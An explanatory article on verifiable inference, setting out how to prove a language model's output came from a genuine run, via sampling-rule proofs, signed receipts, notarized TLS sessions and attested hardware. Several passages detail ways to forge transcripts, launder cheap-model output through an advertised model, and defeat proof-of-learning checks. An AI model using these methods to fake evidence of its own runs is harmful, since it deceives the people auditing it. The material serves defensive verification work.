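# Proving that a language model output came from a genuine run, and how far outputs can be steered

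## What a model run is and what a transcript leaves out

Verifiable inference means showing that a given text came from a given language model running on a given input. ("Inference" is the field's word for using a trained model, as opposed to training it.) Proof is needed because a conversation with a model reaches other people as plain text, which carries no mark of its origin. Anyone can type a chat log by hand, edit a real one, or have a different model write it. Engineers and cryptographers have developed several kinds of evidence: signed records from the company that runs the model, reports from tamper-resistant chips, statistical tests, repetition of the run, and mathematical proofs about the computation. The value of this evidence depends on how much the prompt shaped the reply. Whoever writes the prompt has a good deal of control, so a genuine output may reflect the prompt's author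 more than the model.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a system for producing cryptographic proofs of model runs. It notes that someone who sends a prompt to a hosted model receives "text and nothing else". Solberg writes the claim to be proved as an equation, $y = F(W, x, r)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $W$ is the model's weights, $r$ is a number that determines the random choices, and $y$ is the output. Calling an output genuine means claiming that this equation holds for particular values of all four variables. A reader of a chat log has only $y$ and, usually, part of $x$.

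### One run, step by step

A model's weights are the numbers, typically billions of them, learned in training. They stay the same throughout a run. Software cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Solberg's running example is Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its weights. Its vocabulary has 152,064 tokens. The model replaces each token with a list of 5,120 numbers and passes these lists through 64 layers. In every layer, an attention step mixes information into each position from earlier positions only, and a second step transforms each position by itself. The numbers at any position therefore depend only on that token and the ones before it. After the last layer, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means the token is more likely to come next.

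A formula called softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities. As Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, set it out, the probability of token $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

where $T$ is the temperature, a setting that the user or the operator chooses. A high temperature flattens the probabilities. As $T$ approaches zero, nearly all the probability moves to the token with the highest score.

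Suppose the prompt is "Is the bridge safe?" and the vocabulary has only three plausible first tokens, "Yes", "No" and "Perhaps", with logits of 1.79, 1.10 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "Yes", without any randomness. Most chat services sample instead. The software uses a starting number, called the sampling seed, to derive a value between 0 and 1 for each position in the reply. It adds up the probabilities in order (0.6, 0.9, 1.0) and picks the first token whose running total exceeds that value. If the value is 0.72, the model answers "No". The same seed gives the same value and the same answer next time if the probabilities are unchanged. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The first running total then exceeds 0.72, so the model answers "Yes" with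 the same weights, prompt and seed.

This is one of two common procedures. The other, which Rinberg and colleagues attribute to the popular serving program vLLM, adds seeded random noise to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest result. Both procedures choose each token with the correct probability, but the same seed can produce different tokens, so anyone repeating a run has to know which procedure the server used. Many servers also remove improbable tokens before choosing.

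The software then appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again to get the next one. Suppose a full stop has probability 0.8 after "No", and a special stop token, which ends the reply, has probability 0.9 after the full stop. If sampling picks both, the run ends after three tokens. A length limit can also end it. Each chosen token becomes part of the input to later steps, so one different token early on can change the rest of the reply. Solberg counts the stopping rule as part of what a prover must show. Without it, every opening stretch of a valid reply would also be valid, and a server could cut its answers short.

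### The same text in a single pass

A model generates text one token at a time, but it can process a finished text in a single pass. In this teacher-forced pass, the software feeds in the prompt and the whole reply together and gets the model's probabilities at every position. For the reply "No.", the pass returns 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9, which multiply to 0.216, the probability of that exact reply. Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so its logits are the same whether the model picked the preceding tokens or somebody supplied them. A prompt of $P$ tokens and a reply of $G$ tokens need $P + G - 1$ positions, because the last token is never fed back in.

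In Solberg's system, which uses only whole-number arithmetic, the pass gives exactly the same logits as the original token-by-token run. Ordinary servers use floating-point numbers, which are rounded at each step, and the rounding varies with the order of the additions and the number of requests the server handles together. Rinberg and colleagues note that repeated runs often differ for such reasons even with a fixed seed. The single pass is useful for checking outputs because a model typically processes given text three to ten times faster than it generates new text. But the pass would return the same 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9 if a person had typed "No.", so agreement between a text and a forward pass does not show that the model chose the text.

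The execution trace consists of a run's intermediate values, from the input tokens through every layer to the chosen output tokens. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for the record that its method fixes in advance and then opens at randomly sampled points. For a sequence of 16,384 tokens through Qwen2.5-32B, the trace in Solberg's proof system has about $6 \times 10^{11}$ values, or some 37 million per token, too many to fit in the memory of the machine that computes them. The tokens would fit in under 40 kilobytes. A transcript, the visible text of an exchange, contains at most those tokens and often only some of them.

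### What the visible text omits

*What Does Verifiable Inference Get You?* (Kind, 2025) lists four things a provider can change without the user noticing: the input, the settings, the model, and the output on its way back. Users who share a log can also leave things out. A transcript may therefore be missing the following.

- The weights, and the precision of the arithmetic. Providers often store weights in fewer bits to save memory, a practice called quantization. *VeriLLM* (2025) lists lower precision among common undisclosed practices, together with compression of the model's stored intermediate values and removal of some of its weights. Precision can matter a good deal. Solberg's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B, which does its matrix products on 8-bit inputs, had the same most probable token as the 16-bit original at 86.3% of positions in a standard test text.
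- The system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the operator places before the user's message and normally does not display. According to Kind, Anthropic has silently modified the inputs to its models.
- Earlier turns of the conversation. The software feeds them back in with each new message, so they belong to the input of the latest reply. A user can crop them from a screenshot, and a provider can drop them to save computation.
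- An opening that somebody wrote for the model's reply. Some interfaces let the user supply the first words of the answer, and the model carries on from there. Had the user supplied "No", the model would have continued from "No", and in the transcript the supplied word would look like all the others.
- Hidden reasoning. Many models generate a long stretch of working before the visible answer. Providers may withhold it or show a summary, and a different model may have written the summary.
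- The temperature, the other sampling settings and the seed.
- Discarded attempts. At a temperature of 1, the model in the example answers "Perhaps" one time in ten. A person who wants that answer and asks thirty times, with a new seed each time, has a 96% chance of getting it at least once, and can then publish a single log that is entirely real.
- Anything that happened after the run, or instead of it. A provider can edit a reply, or send back a stored answer to a similar question and run nothing at all.

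*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), which proposes a proof system for commercial services, adds that a provider can save money on a request by using a cheaper system prompt or allowing less hidden reasoning. In Solberg's system, the verifier must receive the full sequence of tokens, and it rejects a proof for a sequence with a hidden beginning because that proof is for a different statement. Song's system instead lets the provider keep the system prompt secret but requires the provider to commit to it in advance.

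### Who proves what to whom

The prover is the party that claims an output came from a certain run and supplies the evidence. The verifier checks that evidence. Who fills these roles, and what each party can access, varies with the dispute.

Waldvogel and De Vynck (2026), in *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*, found 12 court cases in two years that cited chatbot logs. In most of the cases they describe, the words that counted were the user's own. A student in Missouri, for example, asked ChatGPT whether there was any way for others to know who had damaged a number of cars. Which weights produced the replies hardly matters in such cases, but it matters much more when the dispute is over what the model wrote. In a wrongful-death suit against OpenAI, the company objected that the complaint contained "selective portions" of the user's chats and gave the court the full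 transcripts under seal, as Tuquero (2025) reported for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. A proof about a single reply would not answer this objection about missing context unless it also covered the earlier turns. The prover in a case of this kind is often a private person who has no access to the model's weights and can pass on only what the service handed over.

When a customer pays for a named model, the customer is the verifier and the provider is the prover. *NANOZK*, a proof system from 2026, addresses the risk that the provider could run a cheaper model, quantize heavily or send cached replies, and customers paying premium prices would not notice. Because the provider holds nearly everything relevant, the system is designed for the worst case, a dishonest provider that has all the weights, keys and user data, can retry a failed proof as often as it likes, and may collude with other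 customers. The customer has the request, the reply, the proof and whatever the provider has published about the model.

Finally, an outside evaluator who has tested a model for dangerous abilities may want to know whether the developer serves the same model to the public. Proving that a single run was genuine would not settle this. The evaluator needs evidence that the test runs and the public runs, which may be months apart and on different machines, used the same weights and ideally the same system prompt. Developers seldom let outsiders inspect either. At a workshop that the research organisation FAR.AI wrote up in *AViD Workshop 2026*, participants discussed how to give assurance about AI systems without unrestricted access to weights or infrastructure.

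### Four terms from cryptography

A weight commitment is a short published value that fixes one exact set of weights without revealing them. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) gives the example of a cryptographic hash, which changes if even one weight changes. Someone still has to link the value to the model's name. Solberg relies on a public registry for this, and anyone can recompute the entries for open-weight models.

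A nonce is a fresh random value that the verifier supplies. It ties the evidence to one request, so the prover cannot reuse old evidence. In Solberg's system, the nonce also helps to set the sampling seed, so the server cannot choose the seed. The server could still refuse to answer until a nonce produces a favorable seed, so Solberg suggests that clients count refusals.

Soundness means that a verifier accepts a false statement with at most a stated, very small probability. Song's stricter setting limits this probability to $2^{-40}$, about one in a trillion, even if a cheating provider makes $2^{64}$ computational attempts.

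A proof is zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement. For a commercial model, Song wants the proof to hide the weights, the number and width of the layers, the number formats, the system prompt, the hidden reasoning and every intermediate value. Solberg's proofs are not zero-knowledge, because each one exposes a small random part of the committed weights. Solberg calculates that a client could reconstruct the whole model from about 19,000 proofs.

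## Why a plausible transcript does not show that a run took place

Most readers of a chat log have only its text, and the model could nearly always have written that text, even if it did not. The softmax formula makes each token's probability an exponential divided by a sum of exponentials, and an exponential is never zero. At any temperature above zero, every token in the vocabulary therefore has some chance of coming next, so any string of tokens, including one typed by a forger, has some chance of being the reply.

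Filters can rule out some logs. Rinberg and colleagues list several that servers may apply before sampling, and Solberg's whole-number rule never picks a token that is less than about 1/8,000 as probable as the most probable one. A log containing a token that a filter in use would have removed cannot be a faithful record of a run with those settings. But a forger who can look up the model's probabilities will avoid such tokens, so a log without them could still be forged.

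Likelihood is not a much better guide. Suppose the model answers "Is the bridge safe?" with "No.", which had a probability of 0.216 in the earlier example, and someone changes the reply to "Yes." If the full stop and the stop token are as probable as before, the forged reply has a probability of 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.432, twice that of the genuine one. Long genuine replies are also very improbable. A reply of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, has a probability of $2^{-100}$, about one in $10^{30}$.

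Perplexity measures how improbable the average token is under a model, so it corrects for length. Rinberg and colleagues discuss it as a way to catch stolen data hidden in replies, but consider it weak because an attacker can alter only those words that keep the perplexity low. Forging a chat log is even easier, because the forger can ask the same model for a draft and change a few words. If 290 of the 300 tokens come from the model, the style will be right. According to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), using the output alone to identify the model that produced it is unreliable, even when the responses are good.

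### Consistent with a run, or produced by one

Numbers from inside the model look harder to fake than prose. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) proposed a compact fingerprint of a model's activations, the intermediate values that its layers compute. As Rinberg and colleagues describe it, the provider records the largest activations in the last hidden layer and their positions. A verifier who has the weights then runs the same text through the model and compares the results. This can expose a provider that has secretly modified the model, since different weights give different activations.

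Checking a fingerprint of the model's activations does not expose a forged reply. Someone can write a reply by hand, put it after the prompt, and run a teacher-forced pass with the real weights. The forger then submits the text with the activations from that pass. When the verifier repeats the pass, the values match, even though the model chose none of the words. Rinberg and colleagues call such fingerprints "proofs of reconstructability rather than generation authenticity".

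A record is *consistent* with a model if running the weights on the prompt and the reply gives the intermediate values in the record. The model *produced* the reply if the record is consistent, each token is the one that the sampling rule picks from the logits at that position, and the reply ends where the rules require. Consistency does not restrict the text, because a forward pass exists for any sequence of tokens. With the vocabulary of 152,064 tokens in Solberg's example, there are about $10^{518}$ possible replies of 100 tokens, and a forger could compute a consistent record for any of them.

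This matters for commerce as well as for forged screenshots. A provider could have a cheap model write the reply and then run the finished text through the advertised model in a single pass, which is several times faster than generating it there. Song calls this laundering. Checking that the activations match the advertised model's would not reveal it. Song proposes testing the final tokens against the advertised model's sampling rule and counting each failure as a violation. If every token passes, Song accepts the result as legitimate speculative sampling, a common way to speed up a server in which a small model proposes tokens and the large model keeps only those its own rule allows. The source of the draft does not matter if the large model's rule selects the same tokens.

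### The full statement

A proof that the model produced a reply has to cover the choice of tokens. Solberg defines a statement with five public parts:

- the weight commitment $C_W$;
- a decoding policy, which consists of the temperature setting, a maximum reply length $G_{\max}$ and the list of stop tokens;
- the prompt $x$, with $P$ tokens;
- the reply $y$, with $G$ tokens;
- a nonce $n_c$ of 256 bits, which the client supplies.

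The sampling seed follows from the public parts other than the reply:

$$r = \mathrm{SHA256}\big(\text{seed} \,\|\, n_c \,\|\, C_W \,\|\, \mathrm{SHA256}(x) \,\|\, \text{policy}\big)$$

Here SHA256 is a standard cryptographic hash function, "seed" is a fixed label, and $\|$ joins strings end to end. Anyone who has the statement can compute $r$. A different prompt, nonce or set of weights gives an unrelated seed.

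The statement is true of a set of weights $W$ exactly when three conditions hold.

1. $C_W$ is a commitment to $W$.
2. For every $t$ from 1 to $G$, the token $y_t$ is the one that the sampling rule selects, using the seed $r$, from the logits at position $P+t-1$ of the text made up of $x$ and $y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}$.
3. No token before the last is a stop token, and either $y_G$ is a stop token or $G = G_{\max}$.

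The sampling rule leaves no choice at all. It turns the logits into whole-number weights $p_j$, one for each token $j$ in the vocabulary, with a total of $Z$. From $r$ and the position $t$, it derives a 30-bit number $u_t$ and scales it to $w_t = \lfloor u_t Z / 2^{30} \rfloor$. The selected token is the only one for which

$$\sum_{j < y_t} p_j \;\le\; w_t \;<\; \sum_{j \le y_t} p_j .$$

This is the running total from the bridge example, written in whole numbers. Each token has its own interval, the intervals do not overlap, and $w_t$ falls into one of them. Exactly one reply is therefore valid for given weights, prompt, policy and nonce.

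If the statement let the prover supply the random value for each position, forging would be trivial. To get "Perhaps", whose interval runs from 0.9 to 1.0, the forger would enter 0.95. Deriving all the values from one seed prevents this, but a prover who chose the seed could still try different seeds until one gave the desired short reply, which is why the client supplies a nonce. The third condition rules out truncated replies and stops a forger from adding a paragraph after the point where the model ended its answer.

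A cryptographic proof does not necessarily establish all of this. Solberg compares the system with Anthropic's FlashProve, which by default checks only that a single token is the greedy choice after a given text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but against a looser criterion than greedy choice. FlashProve does not check sampling, and it accepts a reply that someone has cut short as a valid shorter one.

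### The odds against a forged reply

Suppose a forger types a reply of 100 tokens, and the model gives each of them a probability of 0.5 in its place. The verifier then supplies a nonce, which the forger could not have known. At every position, the resulting random value has an even chance of falling into the typed token's interval. The whole reply matches the seed with probability

$$0.5^{100} = 2^{-100} \approx 8 \times 10^{-31}.$$

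The probability that a typed text matches is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which is the probability that the model would have given this reply in an honest run. More likely texts therefore match more often. A typed "No." matches 21.6% of the time, and a formulaic reply of 100 tokens with a probability of 0.99 each matches about 37% of the time. A match does not deceive the verifier, because the typed text is then the model's reply to that prompt under that nonce, and the statement is true no matter who typed it.

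Editing a genuine reply is a worse strategy than guessing. In the original run, the random value fell into the original token's interval. A substitute token has a different interval, so it always fails the check, and the tokens after it must now match in a changed context. The check takes little compute for someone who has the weights and the recorded seed. Rinberg and colleagues compute the probabilities at all positions in one pass, sample again at each position with the seed, and count the mismatches.

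Ordinary servers round their arithmetic in ways that vary between runs, so a verifier checking their output has to tolerate a few mismatches. Allowing up to five in 100 raises the forged reply's chance of passing only from $2^{-100}$ to about $2^{-74}$. Song's default guarantee is much looser and covers only replies in which at least half of the tokens break the sampling rule. The typed reply breaks it at about half of its positions, so there is a 46% chance that it falls below the threshold and the guarantee does not apply. With a threshold of one in ten, that chance drops to about $2^{-59}$, but Song estimates that proving would take 6.6 times as much work. Song picked the defaults to catch providers that save money by swapping or shrinking the model, and explicitly does not promise to catch small changes to the text, so a dispute about a single sentence would need a stricter setting.

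Greedy decoding removes chance, and Solberg's rule breaks ties in favor of the lowest token number, so each prompt has exactly one valid reply regardless of the nonce. The reply to the bare question about the bridge begins with "Yes", so someone who wants a proof for a reply that begins with "Perhaps" has to change the prompt.

### A proof made after the fact

The three conditions do not specify when or on which machine a run takes place. Suppose a server answers a prompt in January, and in June somebody with the same weights, prompt, policy and nonce repeats the calculation on another machine. In exact arithmetic, the second execution trace is identical to the first and supports the same proof. It would do so even if the January run had never happened. Song acknowledges that a proof establishes that the provider holds a valid trace, but not which chip did the work.

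Song adds that recomputing a trace takes at least as much computation as honest inference, so a provider saves none this way. This is true of the amount of arithmetic, but the elapsed time can be shorter if the prover already has the correct tokens, because one pass is then enough. The prover must first get those tokens, either by running the model or from a model that needs less computation and happened to produce them all.

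A customer who asks whether the named model gives this answer to this prompt does not need to know when the computation took place. A court may need to know what a user read on a certain evening, and a provider could have displayed something else that evening and later proved the reply that its model should have given. The nonce helps a little when the model samples. Nobody can guess its 256 random bits, so a reply that depends on them must have been computed after the client chose them. Under greedy decoding the reply does not depend on the nonce, so the nonce does not show even that. Solberg notes that a server may then store the proof for a repeated prompt and send it again, which is harmless because the reply would be the same. Evidence about the time and the machine has to come from a record made during the run, such as a signed log entry or an attestation from the chip.

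Recomputation also needs the original inputs, which a saved chat log rarely includes. If the model sampled a reply and nobody kept the seed, even the owner of the weights cannot rebuild the run. Searching for a seed that gives the same text would take around $2^{100}$ attempts for the 100-token reply above. Showing that such a seed exists would not prove that the run took place, because roughly $2^{156}$ of the $2^{256}$ possible seeds would yield that reply, whether the model or a person wrote it. The proof has to use the seed that the rules assign to the request.

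### Proof-of-learning, an earlier record that forgers could fake

A record can be consistent with a computation without having been produced by it. Researchers had already run into this problem when they tried to prove that someone had trained a model. Training changes a model's weights in many small steps, each calculated from a batch of data to reduce the model's errors. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed that developers keep a record of these steps. An owner could then show the record in a dispute over a stolen model, and a company that outsources training to other people's computers could use it to check the work.

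The record contains the weights at regular intervals, the data used at each step, signatures of the data, and the training settings. To check a stretch of it, the verifier loads the saved weights $W_t$, repeats the next $k$ steps, and compares the result $W'_{t+k}$ with the next saved weights. Hardware noise makes an exact match impossible, so the verifier accepts if

$$d(W_{t+k}, W'_{t+k}) < \delta$$

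for some measure of distance $d$ and a threshold $\delta$. To save work, the verifier checks only the largest updates in each pass through the data.

*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) reduces the definition of a valid record to a test of consistency, in which each set of weights must lie within a tolerance of what the training rule gives when applied to the previous set. Jia and colleagues knew that many different records can lead to the same final weights, but they argued that working backwards from those weights takes at least as much computation as training, so a thief would have nothing to gain. They analyzed this route and tried several other forgeries, but they had no proof that covered every possible forgery.

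Within months, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) reported a method that takes less computation, in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*. Their forger starts with the stolen final weights and invents the earlier ones. The starting weights must look random, so the forger draws random numbers and arranges them in the same order of size as the final weights, which brings the two sets close together. The forger then fills in intermediate sets of weights, each less than $\delta$ from the next, and slightly alters the training data until training on it barely changes the weights. In most of the experiments, forging the records took less computation than honest training, and the verifier found smaller errors when repeating the forged steps than when repeating honest ones.

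All seven of the original researchers then worked with Congyu Fang on *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022), which found that Zhang's attack depended on lenient settings. On one set of images, the attack used 100 training steps between saved weights and a threshold that let the model differ by 10%. When Fang and colleagues cut both by a factor of ten, the attack stopped working. They pointed out that the verifier, not the forger, should choose these settings.

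The method was still vulnerable. Fang and colleagues built their own forgeries, which worked across different settings and took a fraction of the computation of the earlier ones. One weakness was that any threshold loose enough to accept honest records, which contain some noise, also left room for forged ones. Nobody had a good enough model of the noise to say how tight the threshold could be. Another weakness was that the verifier checked the largest updates, so a forger could make those valid and leave the rest invalid. A threshold that scales with the size of each update defeated every attack known at the time, but Fang and colleagues could not show that it would defeat future ones. They concluded that a provably robust check would require a better understanding of how training works. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) had described a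 related problem. The distance between two sets of weights is a single number, so several different sets can pass at the same step, and a valid record may not describe the training that took place.

A verifier of model outputs is in a better position than a verifier of training, because the sampling rule and the seed leave only one valid reply. The training check accepts any weights within a region around each step, and the forger may also choose the data. The output verifier's advantage shrinks if it allows many mismatches or lets the prover choose the seed.

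For training, the problem remains open. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists proof-of-learning that withstands deliberate forgery as unsolved, citing the attacks by Fang and colleagues. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) sets the weaker goal of deterring rational cheaters, who forge only when they gain from it. To address model theft, it includes the prover's identity in the random seed for training, which ties the training record to one prover, much as Solberg's seed ties a reply to one request.

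## Signed records and attested hardware

A provider knows which weights, prompt and settings it used to produce an output, and it can digitally sign a record of them together with the output. It computes the signature from the record and a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The check fails if even one character of the record changes. A verifier doesn't need the weights or a second run, but has to trust whoever holds the private key.

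### How a provider could sign a reply

In a March 2026 blog post, meawoppl sketched a minimal scheme in which the provider signs a short record for each reply. The record contains the model's name, hashes of the prompt and reply, the time, a request number and the token counts. The provider publishes its public key under its own internet domain, using the same kind of certificates that let browsers recognize websites. The verifier checks the certificate and the signature, hashes its own copy of the prompt and reply, and compares the results with the record. Because the record contains only hashes of the prompt and reply, the user decides who gets to read the conversation.

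Commercial services complicate this because a request often passes through gateways that add settings or instructions, and most replies reach the user a few words at a time. In *AEX*, Guan (2026) proposed a format for these conditions. AEX, short for "attestation extension", adds one field to the request and one to the reply and leaves the rest unchanged. It works with JSON, the format of named text fields that many model services use.

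Suppose a client sends the question "Is the bridge safe?" and asks for a signed reply. The client supplies a nonce $N$ and chooses which fields of the request the signature has to cover: all of them, all except a named list, or only a named list. With the last option, the record also notes which of the named fields were absent, so a gateway cannot quietly add a temperature setting that the client left out. The software puts the request and the reply into a standard form, in which spacing and the order of fields make no difference, and computes two hashes:

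$$c_{\text{req}} = \mathrm{SHA256}\big(\text{label}_1 \,\|\, (B, R_B, N)\big), \qquad c_{\text{out}} = \mathrm{SHA256}\big(\text{label}_2 \,\|\, O\big)$$

Here $B$ is the client's choice of fields, $R_B$ is the chosen part of the request, and $O$ is the complete reply. The issuer, AEX's term for the party that signs, puts both hashes into an object and signs it.

The verifier computes the same hashes from its own copies, looks up the issuer's public key, checks the signature and decides whether to trust the issuer. If someone has changed "No." to "Yes.", the second hash no longer matches. The nonce exposes reused records and also protects privacy. Without a nonce, anyone who saw the record of a short request could hash likely questions until one matched.

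For a reply that arrives in pieces $C_1, \dots, C_n$, AEX links the hashes of the pieces in a chain:

$$s_0 = \mathrm{SHA256}\big(\text{label}_3 \,\|\, c_{\text{req}} \,\|\, c_{\text{eff}}\big), \qquad s_i = \mathrm{SHA256}\big(s_{i-1} \,\|\, \mathrm{SHA256}(\text{label}_4 \,\|\, i \,\|\, C_i)\big)$$

The value $c_{\text{eff}}$ is the hash of the request after any declared changes on the way to the model, and equals $c_{\text{req}}$ if there were none. The issuer signs $s_n$ along with the last piece. If the reply "No." arrives as "No" and then a full stop, the final value is $s_2$. Deleting, swapping or altering a piece changes that final value, as does sending the same text in one piece. The issuer can also sign some of the earlier values, so that a client whose connection breaks after 40 pieces can tell whether the issuer had signed for those 40.

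A gateway that deliberately changes a request or reply signs a receipt containing the hashes from before and after the change. For example, a gateway that adds a safety instruction signs a receipt linking $c_{\text{req}}$ to $c_{\text{eff}}$. For replies, the original issuer signs a hash of what it sent, and a filter that removes a phone number signs a receipt linking that hash to the hash of the edited text. The verifier checks that the receipts form an unbroken chain, without needing to see the original. AEX forbids signed partial values in this case because a signed beginning of the original reply is not a beginning of the edited one.

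Guan tested AEX on a single computer with a simulator in place of a language model. Median verification times in five scenarios ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. However, the test did not involve real providers or independently written software.

### What a signature leaves open

According to Guan, the signature shows only that a trusted issuer signed a link between a particular request and a particular output. It does not prove which weights or hardware the provider used, rule out a hidden system prompt or a hidden search for documents, or show that a gateway's edits were reasonable or that the reply is true. The verifier also checks none of the three conditions from the previous section. An employee with access to the key could type "Yes." and sign it as the reply to the question about the bridge, and every check would succeed.

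At many services, the client resends the earlier turns of a conversation, including the model's replies, and can make up those replies. AEX would hash the invented replies as part of the request. Only the last reply counts as output, so a signed record of a long conversation may contain only one message that the issuer actually sent.

Song dismisses signed receipts because they come from the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect. That objection is fair when a customer suspects the provider of running a cheaper model, but it is much weaker when a user is suspected of forging a screenshot, because the provider has no obvious reason to help the forger. A signature would settle most such disputes, and it would also stop the provider from later denying a reply it signed.

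As of late 2026, no large provider is known to sign its text replies so that outsiders can check them. meawoppl found none in March, and in November Song still described customers as unable to verify the model, its precision or the hidden prompt. meawoppl estimates that adding signatures would take an afternoon of engineering, which seems optimistic given the gateways and streams that AEX has to handle. meawoppl suspects that providers hold back for commercial reasons, since a signed reply can convince many readers but the provider is paid only once. None of the companies has confirmed this. Some smaller services do offer receipts. For example, Phala's product page, *Confidential AI Models*, advertises model access with a "hardware-backed receipt" for each response.

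### Notarized web sessions

A user can also obtain evidence without the provider's help. Browsers and other programs communicate with servers through TLS, the encryption protocol behind "https" addresses. When a session starts, the server proves its identity with a certificate, and both sides derive the same secret keys, which they use to encrypt and authenticate everything that follows. The client knows that a reply came from the server because nobody else has the keys. A saved recording of the session doesn't prove this to a third party, because the client has the keys too and could have written the reply.

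TLSNotary, an open-source project, and DECO, a protocol that Cornell Tech researchers published in 2020, solve this problem by splitting the client's keys into two shares. The client holds one share, and a second party, the notary, holds the other.

1. The client and the notary jointly open a connection to the server. Neither of them has the complete keys, and the server needs no changes.
2. They encrypt the client's request through a joint computation that does not reveal the request to the notary.
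3. The client receives the encrypted reply and commits to it at a point when it could not yet have forged one.
4. The client obtains what it needs to authenticate and read the reply, and the notary signs the commitment.
5. The client later shows chosen parts of the session to others, with evidence that these parts match the commitment. It can hide the rest, such as a password.

In DECO, the verifier acts as the notary, which leaves one fewer party to trust, but the result convinces only that verifier and those who trust it. If the notary is a separate party, a client who colludes with it can forge any session. DECO also lets the client prove a fact about a reply in zero knowledge, without revealing the reply.

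The evidence shows that the server with a particular certificate sent particular bytes. The reply usually includes a model name field, but the server fills it in and can write anything there. A session with a server that secretly runs a smaller model, or returns a stored answer, looks the same. If the user bought access from a reseller, the certificate belongs to the reseller. This is common in research. An audit that Guan cites found 17 unofficial services in use across 187 papers.

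A notarized session is strong evidence that the user has not tampered with the record. When a program calls the model service directly, the session contains the complete request, including the system prompt, the settings and any opening words that the client wrote for the model's reply. The verifier should insist on seeing the whole request, because a client that is allowed to hide a password could also hide an instruction to answer "Yes". The session does not show how many other sessions the client ran and discarded.

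### Provider logs and shared links

Courts have so far used ordinary records, which can be authenticated without checking the model. In US federal courts, Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the party offering a record to present enough evidence for a jury to find it genuine. Testimony from someone who took part in the chat can be enough, and so can details that point to the supposed author. Under Rule 902, a written certificate can replace a live witness. A company can certify records it routinely keeps, and an examiner who has copied a phone can certify that the copy's hash matches the original's. The other side may still dispute the record, and the jury decides how much weight to give it.

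Investigators obtain chat records through phone searches, subpoenas, evidence exchanged in lawsuits, and reports from AI companies. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) describes a case that began with a company report. Darren Zhou, a ChatGPT user in Palm Beach County, Florida, repeatedly wrote about plans to harm an ex-girlfriend, and OpenAI contacted the FBI, which passed the information to local police. Officers identified her and learned that Zhou had sent her anonymous messages. They arrested him in May 2026, and in August he pleaded guilty to stalking and making electronic threats and received eight years of probation. Because he pleaded guilty, the chat records were never tested at trial.

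The messages to the woman gave the police evidence from outside OpenAI's systems that was consistent with the chats. Such corroboration is often more persuasive than any property of the log. It helps far less in disputes about what the model wrote, because a model's reply may appear only in the log and on the user's screen. Whoever keeps the log can also have an interest in the outcome. In the wrongful-death suit against OpenAI, the company itself supplied the full transcripts.

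An employee with enough access could change or delete entries before the company exports them. A provider could limit this risk by publishing a hash of each day's log, or by depositing it with an outsider. Anyone could then detect later edits, but not a false entry already in the log when the provider computed the hash.

Some chat services let users publish a conversation as a page on the provider's website. A link to this page is better evidence than a screenshot because the reader gets the text directly from the provider. However, the provider's certificate authenticates the page only for that reader when they load it, and the provider or the user may be able to remove the page later. A notarized session could preserve a record of the page. The page may omit the system prompt, the user's standing instructions or abandoned versions of the conversation.

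### From the chip's key to the signed reply

With attested hardware, the signing key belongs to a program inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the machine that the company's staff cannot reach. According to Anthropic, even the operating system cannot read this environment's memory, debugging tools do not work inside it, and it can produce a signed statement about the code it is running. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes the effect as a separation of roles in which a cloud company runs the chip, a chip maker secures it, and the customer controls the data.

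Large models run mainly on graphics processors (GPUs) directed by a conventional processor, so both need protection. Intel and AMD provide it for the conventional processor, and Nvidia provides it for its Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) built a model service that uses such protection, described in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*. The following chain combines their design with the account of current hardware in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026).

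1. The chip maker certifies a key inside each processor. In Intel's version, this key certifies a second one, the attestation key, which signs reports. The verifier follows the certificates back to Intel.
2. The processor starts a virtual machine with encrypted memory and hashes the software that it loads at launch. The signed report contains this hash, called the measurement. In Cai's design, it covers the core of the operating system, its start-up files and its start-up options. The measured start-up code then checks the contents of the disk, which include the program that runs the model.
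3. The GPU starts in a confidential mode, produces its own signed report and encrypts its traffic with the processor. It releases the keys for this traffic only after the chain of reports has passed the check.
4. The program hashes the model's weights and compares the result with the expected value. If the weights are secret, a constant hash shows only that the same name always refers to the same weights.
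5. The program generates its own pair of keys inside the protected environment, and the service publishes a hash of the public key with the attestation data. Users can then check that their encrypted connection ends inside the measured program.

The developer has to publish the program's code, because the verifier cannot learn what a program does from its hash alone. Somebody then has to read the code and confirm that it samples each token from the model and cannot insert a prepared answer. The code may legitimately add a system prompt, but the verifier cannot check its wording unless the program discloses the prompt or a hash of it. The measurement also describes the software only at launch, so it does not change if an attacker exploits a bug an hour later.

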